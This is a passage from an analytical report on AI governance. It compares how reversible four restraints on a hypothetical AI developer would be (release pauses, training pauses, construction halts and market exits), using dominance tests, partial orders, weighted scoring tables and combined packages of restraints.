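| The team has lost its skill | Alder and the people it hopes to hire | Hard to judge before the first large run | Partly, since new staff still need practice |

Most developers would prefer the repairs, although all three restraints take the same time and cost the same to reverse. They could plan around a delay of five to seven months and spend more to shorten it. If there were even a small chance that the regulator would never grant the permit, an average time would no longer make sense.

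The objection still holds when the need for consent or skill only adds delay. A regulator that always approves after exactly 60 days amounts to a 60-day wait, so Alder should count it only under time.

The same problem arises when someone adds the scores together. Suppose a slower permit process raises both the time score and the third-party score by two steps. With a weight of 0.25 on each axis, the total rises by 1.0, though the delay alone would have raised it by 0.5. Alder could avoid this by estimating time and cost as if everyone agreed and the team were intact, and scoring consent and skill separately. But its time figure would then be a best case instead of a forecast.

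### Dominance and partial order

One measure dominates another if it is at least as easy to undo on every axis and easier on at least one. The dominant measure ranks as more reversible whatever positive weights people give the axes, so they can agree on the order without agreeing on which axis matters most. Counting an axis twice doesn't change the order either, because it doesn't change which measure does better on that axis.

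Dominance is also transitive, so if a release pause dominates a training pause, and a training pause dominates some kind of exit, the release pause dominates that exit too.

If neither measure dominates, they are incomparable, which is different from being equally reversible. One may be much cheaper to undo, while undoing the other may depend much less on outsiders. A ranking that leaves some pairs incomparable is called a partial order. Fattore and De Capitani (2025) recommend partial orders for categories that have an order but no numerical size, such as "low, medium, high".

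*An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, from the British Government Analysis Function, puts the check for dominance before any questions about people's preferences. The check often settles little because dominance is rare in practice, according to *Multi-criteria analysis*.

Many of the scores are ranges, so a strict test for comparing two measures is to give one its worst score on every axis and the other its best. If the first is still at least as easy to undo on every axis, the order holds wherever the true scores lie within the ranges.

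### The six pairs

To compare the measures fairly, suppose that Alder chooses one and keeps it for two years while its rivals carry on. In a release pause, Alder keeps training models and selling its older ones, then releases its newest model when the pause ends. The scores for halts and light exits covered about a year, and the table assumes that they stay within the same ranges for a second year.

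| Measure, two years | Time | Cost | Third parties | Tacit capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | Days to weeks | Low | Medium | Low |
| Training pause | Months or longer | Moderate to high | Medium | Medium to high |
| Construction halt | Weeks to years | Low to high | Medium to high | Low |
| Market exit | Days to years | Low to high | Medium to high | Low to medium |

The strict test puts two of the six pairs in order. A third is in order unless the exit is a light one.

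| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Release pause and training pause | Release pause easier |
| Release pause and construction halt | Release pause easier, or equal at the extremes |
| Release pause and market exit | Release pause easier than a full exit; no fixed order with a light one |
| Training pause and construction halt | No fixed order |
| Training pause and market exit | No fixed order |
| Construction halt and market exit | No fixed order |

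The clearest result is that a release pause is easier to reverse than a training pause. Alder needs at most weeks and a little money to release its newest model, while restarting training takes at least months and a moderate sum, and its engineers are out of practice. It depends on outsiders equally in both cases.

Release pauses and construction halts are closer in reversibility. If Alder has kept its permits, power contract and contractor, it might resume building within weeks at low cost, which would make the halt as easy to undo as a release pause in the worst case. For all other values in the ranges, the release pause is easier to undo.

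A light exit can be quicker to undo than a release pause. Alder's newest model is already running for customers elsewhere, so Alder only has to change its terms of service. But if the host government objects, Alder depends more on others than it would after a release pause. A full exit is harder to undo than a release pause on every axis.

A training pause never dominates a construction halt, because Alder loses more know-how in a pause. Builders who leave a halted site stay in practice on other sites. If Alder keeps its permits and its place in the queue for power, and the site needs no redesign, the halt is easier to undo on every axis where the two differ. If Alder loses its place in the queue, the halt may take years to undo, and neither measure dominates.

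A market exit can be easier or harder to undo than a training pause. A light exit from a country with a friendly government is easier to undo. A full exit is harder to undo, provided that Alder kept its research team together during the pause. If the team broke up, Alder lost more know-how than it would have through the exit, and the two can't be ranked.

A construction halt is also easier to undo than a full exit. It can be easier or harder to undo than a light exit, because returning from a light exit takes days unless a hostile host government blocks it.

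More pairs of measures could be ranked if the measures were defined more narrowly. "Market exit" covers both a change in the terms of service and the sale of a whole business, so its scores span almost the entire scale. "Training restraint" would be just as broad if it included caps. A mild training cap, unlike a full pause, might be easier to undo than the release pause because Alder would need nothing from outsiders, but nobody has yet lifted a cap after two years.

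### How weights decide the rest

When neither measure dominates, the order depends on how much each axis matters. Suppose Alder is comparing a construction halt, which would make it lose its place in the queue for power, with withdrawing a product from a country whose government may object to the product's return. The scores below are illustrative, and 4 is the hardest to undo.

| | Time | Cost | Third parties | Tacit capacity | Weighted total |
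|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights if time and cost matter most | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | |
| Construction halt | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.55 |
| Market exit | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.80 |
| Weights if third parties and tacit capacity matter most | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | |
| Construction halt | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.95 |
| Market exit | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.20 |

The halt is harder to undo than the exit under the first set of weights, and the second set gives the opposite ranking. A company with little cash in a close race might choose the first set, while one that expects trouble with foreign governments might choose the second.

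If time and cost have equal weights, and so do third parties and lost know-how, the halt is harder to undo only when time and cost together make up more than 40% of the total weight. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, the halt is harder to undo in about 64% of cases. That percentage is a useful measure of how far the ranking depends on the weights, but it does not show which weights are right.

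No statistical method can show that either. The OECD describes weights as value judgements whichever method produces them, and notes that equal weights are also a choice. Its handbook ranks 23 countries by technological achievement using five weighting methods. Norway's rank varies from 5th to 16th, while Finland comes first under all five, tied under one. Finland scores poorly for patents, so a country can lead under several reasonable sets of weights without dominating the others.

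A cautious way to use weights is therefore to try several sets and keep only the parts of the ranking that hold across them. *An Assessment of Weighting Methodologies for Composite Indicators* (2012) takes a similar approach to an index of economic well-being, using strong and weak rules to decide when one country ranks above another across several weighting schemes.

### What goes wrong when ordinal scores are added

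A score of 4 on an ordinal scale means only "harder than 3", so a ranking by average score can depend on which numbers are used as labels. With equal weights, the halt in the example averages 3.25 and the exit 3.00. Suppose Alder now gives a government able to refuse for good a 6 on third-party dependence instead of a 4. The order of the measures on that axis stays the same, but the exit's average rises to 3.50, above the halt's. *From Composite Indicators to Partial Orders* calls the results of treating such data as quantities "quite arbitrary and questionable".

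Adding the scores also lets a good score on one axis make up for a bad score on another. In the OECD's example, a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 has the same total as one that scores 6 on everything, though life in the two would be very different. For restraints, adding can hide a veto, such as the Chinese government's over Nvidia's return to China. Nvidia's exclusion might score 1, 1, 4 and 1, because the company had the chips, money and skill to return but lacked the government's consent. The average of 1.75 makes the exclusion look easier to undo than a measure that scores 2 on everything, even though a company could undo only the second by itself.

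Multiplying the scores reduces this problem, but only if a higher score means a measure is easier to reverse, so Alder would first have to flip the scale. The exclusion would then score 4, 4, 1 and 4, and the other measure would score 3 throughout. The exclusion still looks easier to reverse on an ordinary average, with 3.25 against 3. It looks harder on a geometric average, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, with 2.83 against 3.

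A further difficulty with adding time to third-party dependence is that scores can be added only if the value of doing better on one axis does not depend on the others. Shortening Alder's repairs from two months to one brings the restart forward by a month if the permit is certain to arrive tomorrow, but not at all if the permit will take a year, because Alder can make the repairs while it waits.

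*Multi-criteria analysis* suggests two remedies. One is to merge the axes that depend on each other, for example into "time to restore, including the wait for consent", though this would hide who controls the delay. The other is to set a minimum standard and reject any option that falls below it. Alder could rule out every measure with less than an 80% chance of consent, then compare the rest on time and cost. A minimum standard seems better suited to reversibility, because neither speed nor money can make up for a refusal that nobody can overturn.

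People like a single score because, as *Partial Order as Decision Support between Statistics and Multicriteria Decision Analyses* notes, only a single number can guarantee that every pair is comparable. But if the facts leave two measures incomparable, their ranking depends on the weights the score's designer chose. The manual advises against 0 to 100 scales unless the analysts plan to weight the scores properly afterwards, because readers might wrongly conclude that they can add up the scores themselves.

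### Changing the duration, scope or target

The results for release pauses assume that the measures last equally long. A two-week halt at a building site is easier to undo than a five-year government ban on releasing new models, even though a release pause is easier to undo than a construction halt of the same length. The two-week halt ends long before a permit lapses, the contractor's crew can return within days, and no know-how is lost. After the five-year ban, the developer needs the government's consent and has to win back customers.

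| Change from the two-year comparison | Release pause and training pause | Release pause and construction halt |
|---|---|---|
| Both last two weeks | Little difference | Little difference |
| A government imposes both | Release pause easier | Release pause easier |
| Every developer stops | Release pause easier, by a wider margin | Release pause easier, by a wider margin |
| The release pause also covers older models | Release pause easier | No fixed order |
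| A five-year release ban against two weeks of the other measure | Training pause easier | Construction halt easier |
| The target is the old level of sales | Release pause probably easier | Construction halt probably easier |

All the entries are inferences, although the short pauses of 2026 support the claim that release and training pauses differ little at two weeks. The ranking stays the same when a government imposes both measures, because both become more dependent on third parties to the same degree. The gap between them widens when every developer stops, because customers have no rival's newer model to switch to, while developers everywhere lose the skills for large training runs and specialist builders find other work.

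If the developer also withdraws its older models, the staff who serve customers lose practice, so the release pause leads to a greater loss of know-how than halting work at a building site.

Two measures that last equally long can change places in the ranking, depending on what has to be restored. If the goal is to restore sales, a pause in building data centers may leave little to recover, because the developer can still improve its models and sell them on the chips it has. A developer that holds back new models for two years loses customers to rivals and has to win them back. But if the goal is to return to the old trend in capability, the release pause is the easiest to reverse, because training continued throughout.

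The ranking can also change abruptly when a permit, contract or option expires, so a developer should check those dates before relying on a comparison made for a single duration.

### Packages of restraints

Developers and governments often combine restraints. Undoing a combination takes at least as long as undoing its slowest necessary part. Suppose Alder has paused releases, paused training and stopped work on a data center. Once the restraints are lifted, it needs two weeks to release a model, six months to restart training and 12 months to finish the data center.

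| What Alder wants back | Necessary parts | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| A model on sale | Release | 2 weeks |
| Training at the old pace on existing chips | Training | 6 months |
| Everything, with all the work in parallel | All three | 12 months |
| Everything, with a month of trial runs at the new site | All three, and the runs wait for the site | 13 months |

Access to different models can also return at different times. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5, it was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

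The other axes combine differently. The costs of restoring each part mostly add up, and the more consents Alder needs, the less likely it is to get them all. Alder may also lose more know-how under the package than it would under the separate measures. If only training is paused, engineers can keep in practice by preparing new models for release, but if releases are paused as well, they have less to do and more reason to leave.

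A package of measures can nearly always be ranked against any one of its parts, like the nested levels of nuclear disarmament. Pausing both training and releases is at least as hard to undo as pausing training alone, unless the release pause somehow makes training easier to restart. So adding a measure to a package nearly always leaves it at least as hard to undo as before, even if the individual measures cannot be ranked.

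A government can shorten the wait by first lifting the measure that takes longest to undo. In the example, it could allow construction at once, training after six months and releases two weeks before the end of the year. If no job depends on another, Alder would have everything back after 12 months, just as if the government had lifted all three measures on the first day. Only construction would be under way for the first six months, and the government could still change its mind before any training resumed.
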